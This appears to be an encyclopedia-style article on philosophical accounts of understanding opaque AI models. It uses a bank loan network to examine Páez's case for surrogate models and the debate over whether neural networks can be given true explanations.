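# Pragmatic and naturalistic accounts of understanding in artificial intelligence

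## Opaque models and the devices used to explain them

Pragmatic and naturalistic accounts of understanding in artificial intelligence are philosophical accounts of what it takes for a person to understand an AI model or one of its decisions. Whether an AI system itself understands anything, such as the sentences it produces, is a separate question with its own literature. The accounts draw mostly on the philosophy of science and bear on explainable AI (XAI), the field that builds and tests ways to make complicated models understandable. The philosopher Andrés Páez named the project in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), where he argued that researchers need an account of understanding before they can say what their explanations are for.

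Earlier AI programs were easier to explain. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, trace explainability back to systems such as MYCIN, a 1970s program that applied explicit rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs. A doctor who doubted its advice could ask to see the rules behind it. Most models that learn from data contain no such rules.

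### A bank's loan model

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a neural network. The network takes twenty facts about an applicant, such as income, debts, missed payments and years in their current job, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 0.5, so it refuses an applicant who scores 0.41.

*GFGE* (Zhong 2026), which sets out a common framework for XAI methods, starts from much the same case and points out that people in this position want more than the verdict. They want to know why they got it, whether it was fair and what they could change. Other stakeholders, meaning anyone else who builds, runs, uses, checks or is affected by the model, want other things. The developer wants to find faults in the data or the design. The loan officer, who has to act on the score and face the applicant, wants to know whether it agrees with what experienced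 lenders know about borrowers. A regulator wants to know whether the bank treats applicants lawfully across thousands of cases, which no single refusal can settle. Zhong notes that the transparency requirements of the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act also vary, depending on what the system is used for.

### Why the numbers are not enough

A neural network is a long calculation built from small steps of the same kind. Each step, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function:

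$$a = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_i$ the weights, $b$ the constant (the "bias") and $\sigma$ the fixed function, which is usually nonlinear. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

An algorithm, not a person, sets the network's weights during training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes this process. Training starts with some initial weights and measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, which for the bank are its records of who repaid. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and both steps are repeated many times. Finally, the developer tests the network on cases kept out of the training. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues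 (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks.

The bank's network could be as small as two layers of 100 neurons between the twenty inputs and the single output. It would then have 12,301 weights and constants, and the developer could print them all. With enough patience, she could redo the refused applicant's calculation on paper and get 0.41, but she would still be unable to tell him why he was refused.

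If the bank computed its score as a weighted sum of the twenty facts, each weight would be the amount the score changes when one familiar quantity increases by one unit. In the network, income enters a hundred neurons with a hundred different weights, mixes with the other nineteen facts, passes through the function $\sigma$, and mixes again in the second layer. No single number gives the effect of income, which can differ from one application to the next. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls such networks "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, since anyone with access can inspect every weight, but holds that their logic remains largely unintelligible in terms of the things the networks are about. An opaque model, or black box, is a trained model like this one, whose route from input to output people cannot follow.

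Often no single neuron stands for a concept such as financial strain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work on networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Researchers have proposed this as the reason single neurons respond to several features at once. Work on recovering those features, and the steps of calculation that use them, is called mechanistic interpretability. It has made progress, but Barez and colleagues caution that its explanations are often incomplete, because an analyst may find one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss others.

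Knowing how a network was trained is not enough to understand it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program the training procedure themselves. Stein and Raidl distinguish two things that people may still fail to understand. Prediction opacity is ignorance of which real-world patterns the trained network encodes. Learning opacity is ignorance of why the weights developed as they did, and it persists even for designers with full access, because small differences in the starting weights or the data can grow into large differences later. If the developer trained the loan model again from another starting point, she might get a noticeably different network. The refused applicant faces prediction opacity, which is also the focus of most XAI.

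Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition appears in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), calls a process essentially opaque relative to a person at a time if that person, given the kind of being they are, cannot know all the elements of the process that bear on knowledge. Páez adds that fairly simple models can be opaque to users who lack the background for them, and a decision tree with enough branches can be too complex for anyone to follow. The applicant might not follow the weighted sum, but even the developer cannot follow the network.

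How much a model's opacity matters depends on how people use its output. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so they concluded that a connection probably existed. They then formulated a conjecture that would need its own justification, so the network's opacity did no harm. A bank that refuses a loan because of a score relies on the score itself to justify the refusal, with no separate justification to follow.

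### The devices

Since nobody can follow the network directly, people use simpler aids to understand it. XAI researchers tend to call all such aids "explanations", which Páez thinks threatens to make the word meaningless. "Explanatory device" is a more neutral term for anything used to help people understand a model.

A surrogate model, which Páez calls an interpretative model, is a simple model built to imitate the opaque one. The bank's developer could fit a short decision tree to the network's outputs. The tree might test whether an applicant's debts are above 40% of income and, if so, whether the applicant has missed a payment in the last two years. People then read the tree in place of the network. The tree's worth depends partly on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the network.

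Feature attributions give each input a number for its influence on an output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the network and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP, another method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to their contributions. If the average score is 0.60 and the applicant scores 0.41, SHAP might divide the shortfall of 0.19 into −0.15 for debts, −0.09 for missed payments and +0.05 for income. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can give substantially different results for the same prediction, and that a list of influential inputs does not show how the network uses them.

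Saliency maps do a similar job for images. If the bank also had a network that checked scanned payslips for forgery, a map could highlight the patches of the scan that most affected the network's output. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and others cover parts of the image and record how the output changes.

Examples explain by comparison. The bank could show the loan officer the past applications most similar to the one in front of her, and their outcomes. Páez cites a proposal to do this for doctors, who already justify treatments by referring to earlier cases.

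A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if your debts had been 4,000 euros lower, you would have scored above 0.5. This helps the applicant decide what to do next, if he can make the change. A search not restricted to feasible changes might return one he can't make, such as being ten years older.

Verbal explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences, which a language model may generate. They most resemble the explanations people give each other, but their fluency is not evidence that they are right. Páez discusses one proposal that openly calls its output "rationalization", by analogy with people who give plausible reasons for their behaviour without full access to the real ones.

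### One decision or the whole model

Some of these devices give local explanations, which address a single decision, such as the score of 0.41. Others give global explanations, which address the model's behaviour across all the applications it might receive. Páez calls the corresponding goals post-hoc interpretability, which is understanding a decision after the model has made it, and transparency, which is understanding how the whole model works.

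The same technique can often be used to explain a model locally or globally. Zhong observes that LIME is typically local, but that an analyst can study the model globally by gathering local attributions over a whole dataset. A single local result can mislead if it is read as a global one. Missed payments may sharply lower the score for applicants similar to the one who was refused, but hardly matter for people with large savings. A linear surrogate fitted around his application would mislead a regulator who took it for the bank's general policy. It might also mislead the applicant if his circumstances changed enough to take him outside the region where the surrogate holds.

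### Explanandum, explanans and truth

Philosophers call the statement of what needs explaining the explanandum, and the set of statements that explain it the explanans. Carl Hempel's work in the mid-twentieth century shaped the modern debate about how the two must be related. In his basic model, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must be true and contain a law of nature that the inference needs.

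If the bank used a written rule instead of a network, its decision could be explained by a short argument: the bank refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income; this applicant's debts come to 52%; therefore the bank refused him. The first two statements are the explanans and the third is the explanandum. Although a bank's rule is not a law of nature, the argument has the form Hempel wanted, because anyone who knew the first two statements would have expected the third. For Hempel, an explanation lets people understand why something happened by showing that it was to be expected.

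A factive account of explanation requires both the explanandum (what is being explained) and the explanans (what explains it) to be true. Suppose the loan officer tells the applicant that his income was too low, when his income raised his score and his debts lowered it. On a factive account she has not explained the network's output, even if people on low incomes do default more often, because the explanans has to be true of the network. This requirement is hard for surrogates to meet, since a short decision tree does not calculate its output the way the network does, even where the two agree. Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding, as distinct from explanation, has to be factive.

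In Páez's account, Hempel and the later philosopher Wesley Salmon, who tied explanation to the causal structure of the world, treated understanding as a psychological by-product and left it to psychologists because they wanted explanation to be objective. Whether a person understands depends on what that person believes and can follow, and Hempel thought the quality of an explanation should depend on this no more than the quality of a mathematical proof does. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, disputes this usual reading. He argues that Hempel did regard understanding as the aim of scientific explanation, and could have kept his objectivity by asking what would enable an ideal scientist to understand. That may well be the better reading of Hempel, but it does little for the loan officer, who is not an ideal scientist and has little time between customers.

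### Pragmatic, naturalistic, and a three-way fit

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts the theories of Hempel and Salmon with approaches that start from how people explain things to one another. A pragmatic condition is a fact about the audience, the task, the tools or the time available that affects whether something explains or whether anyone understands it. A pragmatic account holds that such facts help determine whether a person understands a model. On the older view, they affect only how an explanation is presented, not how good it is.

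Naturalism here is the view that philosophy should draw on the findings and methods of the empirical sciences. A naturalistic account of understanding uses evidence from the practice of scientists, who routinely work with simplified models, and from psychological research on what people can follow and where they go wrong. Someone could accept the pragmatic view that explanations must suit their audience but still try to work out what suits it without empirical research. Zhong's paper gives a reason to look at the evidence, since making information about a model visible does not guarantee that the recipient understands it.

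According to Páez, the suitability of a surrogate depends on how well it matches the opaque model, how much its users learn about its limitations, and whether the intended users can comprehend it. All three concern the fit between a device, a model and a person with a task. A decision tree of sixty questions might suit the developer, who can spend an afternoon on it. A version cut down to three questions would suit the loan officer better, though it would be wrong about more applicants. A surrogate can also stop fitting either the model or the person. If the bank retrains its network, last month's tree may no longer match it, though the tree is as readable as ever. If the developer gives the same tree to the applicant, it matches the network as well as before, but he may understand none of it.

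## Páez's argument for aiming at understanding

In his 2019 paper on the pragmatic turn, Páez makes understanding the goal of XAI and judges each device by whether it produces it. XAI researchers usually aim to produce explanations and expect understanding to follow.

Páez has well-known opponents in the philosophy of science. Michael Strevens holds that scientific understanding always involves explanation. Kareem Khalifa goes further and claims that the theory of explanation already contains everything philosophers need to say about scientific understanding. If the same were true of AI, the bank's developer would only have to find the right explanation for the score of 0.41. Páez argues that even if their view is right about science, it is a poor guide to AI, for reasons to do with truth, audiences and trust.

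### Truth, audiences and trust

Philosophers who hold that explanations must be factive, or true, argue that without this requirement Ptolemy's astronomy and the old theory that heat is a fluid would count as genuine explanations. To meet the requirement, a researcher needs access either to the inner workings of what she is explaining or to the full set of causes and probabilities behind its behaviour. Páez thinks opaque models prevent this access. Developers introduce randomness when they select data and train a network, and even someone who knows every weight cannot trace a particular success or failure back through the network's layers. The developer can truthfully describe the network's general design and purpose, but that description does not explain why the network gave a particular applicant a score of 0.41.

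Understanding may not require every claim behind it to be true. Some philosophers require only the central claims to be true. Catherine Elgin drops the requirement altogether, arguing that scientists understand much of the world through idealisations that are literally false. If XAI aims at understanding, a surrogate can therefore succeed without being literally true of the network.

The randomness matters less here than Páez suggests. It affects which network the developer gets, but the finished network gives the same applicant 0.41 every time. His stronger point is that nobody can trace the decision through the layers, though other philosophers dispute whether that makes a true explanation unattainable.

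Páez's argument about audiences starts from a difference between students and users. Physics teachers expect their students to work their way up to the explanations that experts use. Nobody expects a doctor, a parole officer or a loan officer to become a computer scientist, so their understanding of a model will never resemble the developer's. Páez agrees with the computer scientist Tim Miller and colleagues, who complain that AI researchers tend to build explanatory models for themselves, a habit they call "the inmates running the asylum". He wants researchers to use what psychologists know about how people ask questions and choose between answers.

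Several XAI researchers hold that users need an explanation of a decision before they can trust it. Páez imagines a user who has a clear explanation and a model with an excellent record, but who may still decline to rely on it. Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and that decision depends on her goals, her resources and how much risk she can bear. Two loan officers with the same decision tree and accuracy figures could reach different conclusions about whether to rely on it, because one approves overdrafts of 500 euros and the other approves mortgages.

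These considerations do not support the change of goal equally well. Páez's point about trust applies equally to understanding and explanation, since his imagined user already has the best understanding available to her and may still withhold trust. A defender of explanation could accept all of it. In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh report and share the philosopher Juan Durán's objection to the argument about audiences. People need different information, but that concerns how to give explanations and leaves open what an explanation is. The loan officer and the regulator could each receive a different extract from one true explanation. Páez's case therefore depends mostly on his argument about truth. If people could get true explanations of a network's decisions, he would have much less reason to replace explanation as the goal, though it would still be worth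 checking whether anyone understood them.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, also puts understanding first but keeps explanation. He calls a system transparent and interpretable if its stakeholders can understand it, and explainable if it comes with an explanation that puts them in a position to understand why it made a decision. On his account, explanation is one way to produce understanding.

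### Other routes to understanding

Páez takes several examples of understanding without explanation from ordinary science and teaching. He follows the philosopher Peter Lipton, who pointed out that scientists learn about causes by observing, experimenting and handling things, often before anyone has put an explanation into words. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can show someone why a planet sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. That person may understand the motion without being able to explain it in words.

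Handling a system is an even more direct route to understanding it. Someone who moves a lever and watches the rest of the machine respond begins to learn how it works and which states it can be in. Páez counts the ability to bring a system into new, desired states as a sign of understanding.

Other routes to understanding work by comparison and selection. Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals to make natural selection intelligible, although the two differ in many ways. A logic student starts from textbook examples and gradually learns to apply the rules without them. A subway map gets the distances and the position of the tunnels wrong, which makes it easier to read, but it must have the right lines, stations and interchanges. Scientific models also simplify and distort. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) defends XAI against the charge that its explanations must be false by observing that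 scientists idealise all the time and have never demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

Páez finds each of these routes in XAI. Methods such as LIME let users alter inputs and see how the output changes, and case-based methods offer examples. A surrogate model serves as a scientific model of the opaque model.

Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter had noticed the same likeness between surrogates and scientific models, but argued that XAI should focus on something else because scientific models are very different from the explanations that scientists and ordinary people give one another. Páez draws the opposite conclusion and recommends the devices scientists already use to reach an objective understanding of things they cannot describe exactly. He thinks explanation in the traditional sense is unavailable, and he does not want to settle for whatever satisfies a user.

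### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding-why concerns one particular fact, such as the refusal of the applicant's loan, and takes more than knowing the cause. Páez describes a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming, but could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. A loan officer who knows only that the applicant's debts lowered his score is in the same position. She cannot tell him whether paying off half of them would be enough, or whether the same debts would matter if he earned twice as much.

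Objectual understanding concerns a whole system. Páez quotes the philosopher Stephen Grimm, who describes its target as a structure whose parts "depend upon one another in various ways". One of Grimm's examples is the New York subway. Someone who understands it can work out how closing a station will affect journeys elsewhere. Someone who understood the bank's network in this way would grasp how income, debts, missed payments and the other inputs combine to produce scores across all applications.

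Páez takes the idea of functional understanding from psychology, where Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld contrast it with mechanistic understanding. They illustrate both with an alarm clock. The mechanistic explanation for its beeping is that a circuit has connected the buzzer to a power source, and the functional explanation is that its owner set it to wake her at a certain time. Someone can know all about the setting without knowing anything about the circuit. Functional understanding also includes a standard that the mechanism lacks, because the clock is supposed to beep at the set time and fails if it stays silent.

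There is some evidence that people find functional thinking easier and often prefer it. They are also more likely to extend a property from one thing to others with the same function if they understand the property functionally. A functional understanding of the loan model covers what the network is for and how its scores vary with the inputs, but not what happens between input and output.

### From one decision to the whole model

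Páez's most important argument links the understanding of a single decision to the understanding of the model. It draws on Grimm, and its steps are roughly these:

1. A person understands why the applicant scored 0.41 only if she can answer what-if questions about his score.
2. To answer them, she has to grasp how the score depends on the inputs and how the inputs affect one another's influence.
3. Grasping how the parts of a system depend on one another is objectual understanding of that system.
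4. Understanding the decision therefore requires some objectual understanding of the model.
5. Nobody can get this from an opaque model directly, and surrogate models are the best indirect means.
6. Post-hoc interpretability therefore requires a surrogate model.

The first four steps apply Grimm's claim that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a local scale. The person who cannot answer questions about Krakatoa lacks a basic picture of the atmosphere, and acquiring one would let him answer questions about many other events too. Likewise, transparency and post-hoc interpretability would differ only in how much of the model a person understands.

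Many philosophers would reject this reduction because they think understanding-why must be factive but objectual understanding need not be. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man who believes vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, yet it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. An economist who explains a rise in inflation with an idealised model is in a similar position.

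These examples support a narrower conclusion than Páez draws. The engineer relies on a false theory, but Newton's physics is extremely accurate for bridges, and the engineer's account of which part failed may be true. Pritchard's homeowner, by contrast, is wrong about the cause itself. The loan officer who blames the applicant's income instead of his debts makes the same mistake. An idealised surrogate may help her understand the decision, but not if it attributes the decision to the wrong inputs.

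There is also a gap between the last two steps. Páez claims in his abstract that surrogates are necessary, but this does not follow from their being the best available means. If researchers managed to trace the network's calculation for applicants like this one, as those working on mechanistic interpretability hope to, the loan officer might understand the decision without a surrogate.

Another difficulty is that if understanding a decision requires only local objectual understanding, a local device might provide it. LIME's linear model is itself a surrogate with a narrow range, and within that range it shows how the score depends on several inputs at once. Páez nevertheless groups LIME with the functional devices.

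Fleisher defends post-hoc methods against what he calls the rationalization objection, which says they cannot give real understanding because their models compute something very different from the original and sometimes disagree with it. He argues that idealised models in science have the same faults and still help scientists understand a great deal. Páez uses the same comparison to defend surrogates of a whole network. If the comparison supports those surrogates, it should also support a local surrogate, as long as nobody uses that surrogate outside its range.

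### The case against functional understanding

Páez compares a person who has only functional understanding of a model to someone who trusts an oracle. He accepts that functional understanding is sometimes enough, since people who get film or book recommendations from an online service rarely need to know how it chose them. He gives three arguments against settling for functional understanding when the stakes are higher.

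One problem is dataset shift, which happens when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Suppose many of the bank's past borrowers worked at one large factory, so that years in the current job predicted repayment well. If the factory is about to close, long service there no longer predicts repayment, but the network will still give higher scores to applicants who have it. The bank can't detect this from the network's past accuracy. Páez concludes that people need at least a local objectual understanding of the model to be confident that it has found patterns that will last.

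Páez also worries about bias. He thinks developers who aim at functional understanding are more likely to tailor their devices to what users prefer and expect, and so to oversimplify.

His remaining argument is about accountability. When a model's unexpected decision harms someone, a court or regulator needs to know why the model made that decision, because its past accuracy is not enough to determine who is to blame.

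The arguments about shift and accountability succeed against anyone who relies on an accuracy record alone. But functional understanding, as Páez describes it, includes how outputs vary with inputs, and this is often what people need. A loan officer who knew that long service raised scores sharply could foresee the problem when the factory announced its closure, even if she knew nothing about neurons. A regulator could learn whether age changed the score by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's age. If it did, she would have to examine the training data and the developer's choices to find out why, and a surrogate does not describe either of these.

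The worry about bias also applies to surrogates. When the developer cuts her tree from sixty questions to three, she may well keep the three that loan officers find most sensible. Páez concedes in his conclusion that surrogates can give people false assurance that they comprehend a model.

### Is a surrogate functional too?

The difficulty goes deeper, because a surrogate may offer nothing except functional understanding. In the usual notation, which Páez adopts in his later papers, $f$ is the opaque model and $M$ the surrogate, and the developer looks for a simple $M$ such that

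$$M(x) \approx f(x)$$

for the inputs $x$ that matter. If she fits a tree to the network's scores on thousands of applications, everything the tree contains about the network comes from pairs of inputs and outputs. A developer with access to the weights could use them to help build the tree, but the finished tree would still state only which inputs lead to which outputs. Its branches do not correspond to layers or neurons.

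Páez (2019) describes objectual understanding as grasping a system's inner workings. He uses the difference between objectual and functional understanding to rank surrogate models above tools that let people change inputs and observe the results. He argues that changing inputs in this way yields only generalisations that are very weakly supported by evidence, and that real counterfactual reasoning is theoretical and depends on knowing how the model works.

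This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that successful manipulation is a sign of understanding. The two are partly compatible, because manipulation is better evidence of understanding when a person can say in advance what a new change will do. A thief who opens a safe by trying every combination succeeds without understanding the safe, and an applicant who alters figures on a screen until his score passes 0.5 has done much the same.

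But an applicant who tried enough changes and recorded them might reach that point. He would then have learned about the network in the same way as the developer who fitted the tree, though less systematically and from fewer cases. More evidence will solve the problem with tinkering if the problem is that its evidence is weak. If the objection is instead that tinkering doesn't show how the network works inside, it applies to the tree as well.

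The alarm clock example suggests a solution. A guest who has noticed that the clock beeps at whatever time its owner sets can say what would have happened if she had set it for six. He can answer this what-if question without knowing anything about the circuit, though he couldn't say what would happen if a wire came loose. Similarly, the reader of a faithful tree can say what the network would do with different applications, but not what it would do if someone deleted a neuron. That may be all the counterfactual reasoning the applicant and the loan officer need.

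### What Páez changed

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez largely accepts that surrogates are functional. He discusses very simple surrogates, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, and compares them to the toy models scientists use. In his view, they relate to the opaque model only at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which covers what a system computes from which inputs. They contain no information about the steps of the opaque model's calculation or the hardware that runs it.

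He also redefines objectual understanding to match. A person has it if she recognises the model's main features and how it turns inputs into outputs, and can connect these with what she knows about the world. In one of his examples, researchers extracted a decision tree from a model for predicting diabetes risk. A patient can follow a branch and see that lower cholesterol together with less smoking would change the model's classification of him. Every path through the tree is a what-if case, and Páez calls the structure that connects them the "functional scaffolding" for counterfactual reasoning. He now contrasts the general rules provided by a surrogate model, such as this tree, with the piecemeal correlations found by tinkering. In a footnote he allows that developers can collect enough of these correlations to support a hypothesis about which features matter, though he considers a surrogate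 more systematic.

This position is better than the 2019 one because it no longer credits surrogates with information they lack. But it also weakens the earlier ranking, because a surrogate now differs from a set of local results only in coverage and organisation, and an unusually thorough set of local results could narrow that difference. Páez still maintains that local methods alone cannot provide understanding, but he recommends at least combining them with global ones and accepts that developers will still need them.

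Páez later changed what he counts as evidence that someone understands. In *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter for a book on the philosophy of machine learning, he treats understanding as success in using a model, as he also does in the 2024 paper. A good surrogate captures the functional similarities that its user cares about. For Páez, practical ability is how a person shows that she has objectual understanding. Other philosophers treat it as a separate kind of understanding. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding Applied to the Case of AI Assisted Science* (2025) follows Michael Hannon in distinguishing it from both explanatory and objectual understanding.

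In the same chapter Páez gives new reasons for preferring surrogates to local counterfactuals. Small changes in the input can produce very different counterfactuals, and researchers seldom test whether non-experts understand them. He also objects that many methods change one input while holding the others fixed, as if the inputs had no effect on one another. For example, the bank might tell the applicant that he would have passed with 5,000 euros more income. If he gets the extra money by changing employer, his years in his current job fall to zero, and the network may refuse him again.

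The example shows a real fault in the advice, but the bank's statement about the network could still be true, since the network would have approved an application with the higher income and everything else unchanged. The applicant does not know how his job and his income are connected in the world, and a decision tree fitted to the network does not contain that information either. Páez acknowledged this in 2024, describing the correlations in a surrogate as a first step towards causal knowledge. In the chapter he asks for surrogates that are "causal enough" for their users, but does not specify what form they should take.

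### Reliability instead of understanding

Some critics doubt that any of these devices is worth using. Knoks and Raleigh place philosophers of XAI on a scale from optimists to pessimists, with Páez and Fleisher at the optimistic end. Durán, who is more doubtful, argues that a surrogate can explain a network only if the two have some formal connection, such as a shared structure, and objects that nobody has specified it. Páez replies in the 2024 paper that there is no shared structure to find. In his view, a surrogate represents a network because people use it for that purpose, and its value lies in helping them use the network successfully.

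The most pessimistic critics write about medicine. Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a patient who sees an attractive saliency map comes to believe that it shows how the network reached its output. They think she has no good reason to believe this, because the method that produced the map may be as opaque to her as the network. Boris Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". Both groups would rather establish that a model is reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence: methods of verification, tests under varied conditions, the record of earlier uses and the judgement of experts.

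Knoks and Raleigh side with the optimists on the main question, since they see no reason in principle why a simplified model of a network could not give some genuine understanding. But they see a problem with Páez's comparison to science. An economist who builds a simplified model decides what to leave out, and so has some idea when the omissions will matter. A developer who fits a decision tree to a network does not know what the network does with its inputs, so she cannot tell what the tree has omitted. She can get some of the missing information by comparing the two on 10,000 past applications and listing the cases where they disagree. But this will not show her where they would disagree on kinds of application that the bank has yet to receive.

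Knoks and Raleigh also agree with the pessimists that a good record is sometimes enough. A network that reads standardised scans of a single organ is unlikely to receive inputs very different from its training data. Where inputs vary more, a network's past success is a weaker guide. Lending is closer to the second case because borrowers' circumstances change with the economy. The bank may not learn that its network has become unreliable until the loans have gone bad.

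## Whether a neural network can be given a true explanation

Páez wants understanding to replace explanation as the goal of XAI, mainly because he thinks nobody can truthfully explain an opaque model's decisions. But Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks can already be explained, because the accounts of explanation philosophers use for the rest of science apply to networks too. In their view, people still lack explanations they can understand.

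Erasmus and colleagues think XAI researchers confuse explanation with understanding. Many researchers accept that more accurate models are less explainable, and some add that people need an explanation before they can judge whether a system is trustworthy. Together these claims imply that the more accurate a diagnostic system becomes, the harder it is to tell whether to trust it, which is odd because accuracy ought to count in its favour. Erasmus and colleagues reply that if accuracy trades off against anything, it is understanding rather than explainability.

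### Complexity and explanation

Their main premise is the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that making an explanation more complex does not make what it explains less explainable. The clearest case is deduction. If a fact $x$ follows from laws $L$ and observations $E$, and a longer list of laws $L^*$ entails $L$, then $x$ also follows from $L^*$ and $E$. For example, a steel ball on a table moves when someone brings a magnet close. We can explain this briefly with the law that magnets attract ferrous metals, or at length by adding the distance, the friction and detailed laws of force and motion. The longer explanation is harder to understand, but the movement still follows from it.

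The thesis is plausible for deduction, but it applies only to explanations that somebody already has, and does not show that anyone has a true explanation of a neural network. Páez replied with a dilemma in *Axe the X in XAI*, posted in March 2024. If "explanation" means whatever produced an output, known or unknown, every output has one and the thesis is trivial. If it means a true description that someone can write down, he thinks the thesis is false for neural networks. Erasmus and colleagues also reject the trivial reading, because people who call for explainable AI want explanations that someone can give them. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anyone can write a true description of what produced a network's output.

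### Deducing a classification from the weights

Erasmus and colleagues use the example of an image classifier that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to sort mammograms by breast density, which affects cancer risk. The first seventeen of its eighteen layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of weights across the image to pick out patterns. The last layer turns the results into a probability for each of four classes: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. The developers trained the network on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977 others, where it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time. In a trial at the hospital, it agreed 90% of the time.

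Suppose the network classifies one patient's mammogram as dense. On Hempel's deductive-nomological account, we explain this classification by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law. Erasmus and colleagues use as premises the network's connections and weights, the rule that it outputs the most probable class, and the mammogram's pixel values. They treat the weights and the rule as law-like.

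Páez objects that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded summaries of particular facts, and Páez thinks a description of a trained network is such a summary, with one fact for each weight. But the weights determine an output for every possible image, including images nobody has taken yet. Páez acknowledges this earlier in the same chapter, where he compares a model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs.

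One can also rearrange the derivation so that the law does not include the weights. Let $f_w$ be the calculation that a network of this design performs with weights $w$.

1. Any computer that correctly runs $f_w$ on an image $x$ outputs the class to which $f_w$ gives the highest probability.
2. The hospital's computer is correctly running $f_w$.
3. The patient's mammogram has the pixel values $x$.
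4. For $x$, the class to which $f_w$ gives the highest probability is "dense".
5. Therefore the computer outputs "dense".

The first premise is now general, and the weights are part of a particular fact about one computer. But the premise is close to a definition of running a calculation correctly. No experiment could refute it, so it is not a law of nature. Páez is right that the derivation fails Hempel's test, but all five statements can be true, which is what he needed to rule out.

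A worse fault is that the derivation does not separate the facts that affected the result from those that did not. Philosophers have long criticised Hempel's account with the example of hexed salt. Someone casts a spell on some salt and puts it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this salt will, but the spell has nothing to do with it. Erasmus and colleagues accept that adding claims about hexing makes an explanation worse, but deny that it stops being an explanation. By that standard, a printout of every weight in the classifier explains the result. The printout would include weights that made no difference to how this mammogram was classified, and a radiologist who read it would not learn which part of the image mattered.

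Páez makes the related objection that nobody can interpret the weights in terms of the original features. This is his best objection to the derivation, but it concerns what people can understand, and Erasmus and colleagues agree with him about that.

### Whether anyone can check the weights

Páez has another objection that, if it worked, would block every true description of a network's inner workings. He claims that nobody can verify the weights because nobody has direct access to the hidden layers, the layers between input and output. He supports this with the problem of identifiability, which he takes from a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters.

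Neural networks generally fail this condition. If the developer of the bank's loan network swapped two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, every applicant would get the same score as before. A network with two layers of 100 neurons has $(100!)^2$ equivalent arrangements, which she could not tell apart with any amount of data. Páez concludes that nobody can know which of the equivalent networks produced a given output.

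But the developer does not have to infer the weights from data, because she can read them in a file on the bank's computer. She can also record the value of every neuron while the network scores an application. Non-identifiability concerns which parameters training could have reached, and the file contains the ones it did reach. In 2019, Páez argued, without needing the non-identifiability objection, that even someone who examined all the weights would not understand a particular decision.

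Identifiability matters more to people who cannot inspect the network's weights. A regulator who can only submit applications and read the scores cannot work out the exact weights, though she might have the legal power to demand them. Identifiability also matters to anyone who wants to use the network to learn about borrowers. Páez notes that a deep model often has a very large number of possible settings with similar accuracy. If one setting relies on debts and another on years in the current job, a true explanation of the first network's scores does not show that debts make people default.

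### Explaining the accuracy instead

Hempel's second account, the inductive-statistical one, replaces strict laws with statistical ones. For example, a gene mutation that makes breast cancer more likely can help explain why a patient who carries it has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to the classifier's accuracy. They cite the training procedure and the set of mammograms, which together make accurate outputs probable.

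Páez replies that Hempel designed the account for individual events, and that Erasmus and colleagues have changed what they are explaining. If they applied the account to the patient's mammogram, they could say that a reliable network will probably classify a dense breast as dense. This gives a reason to expect the right answer but does not explain how the network reached it. Páez is right. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the system might want an explanation of its accuracy, but the patient's doctor wants to know how the network classified one image.

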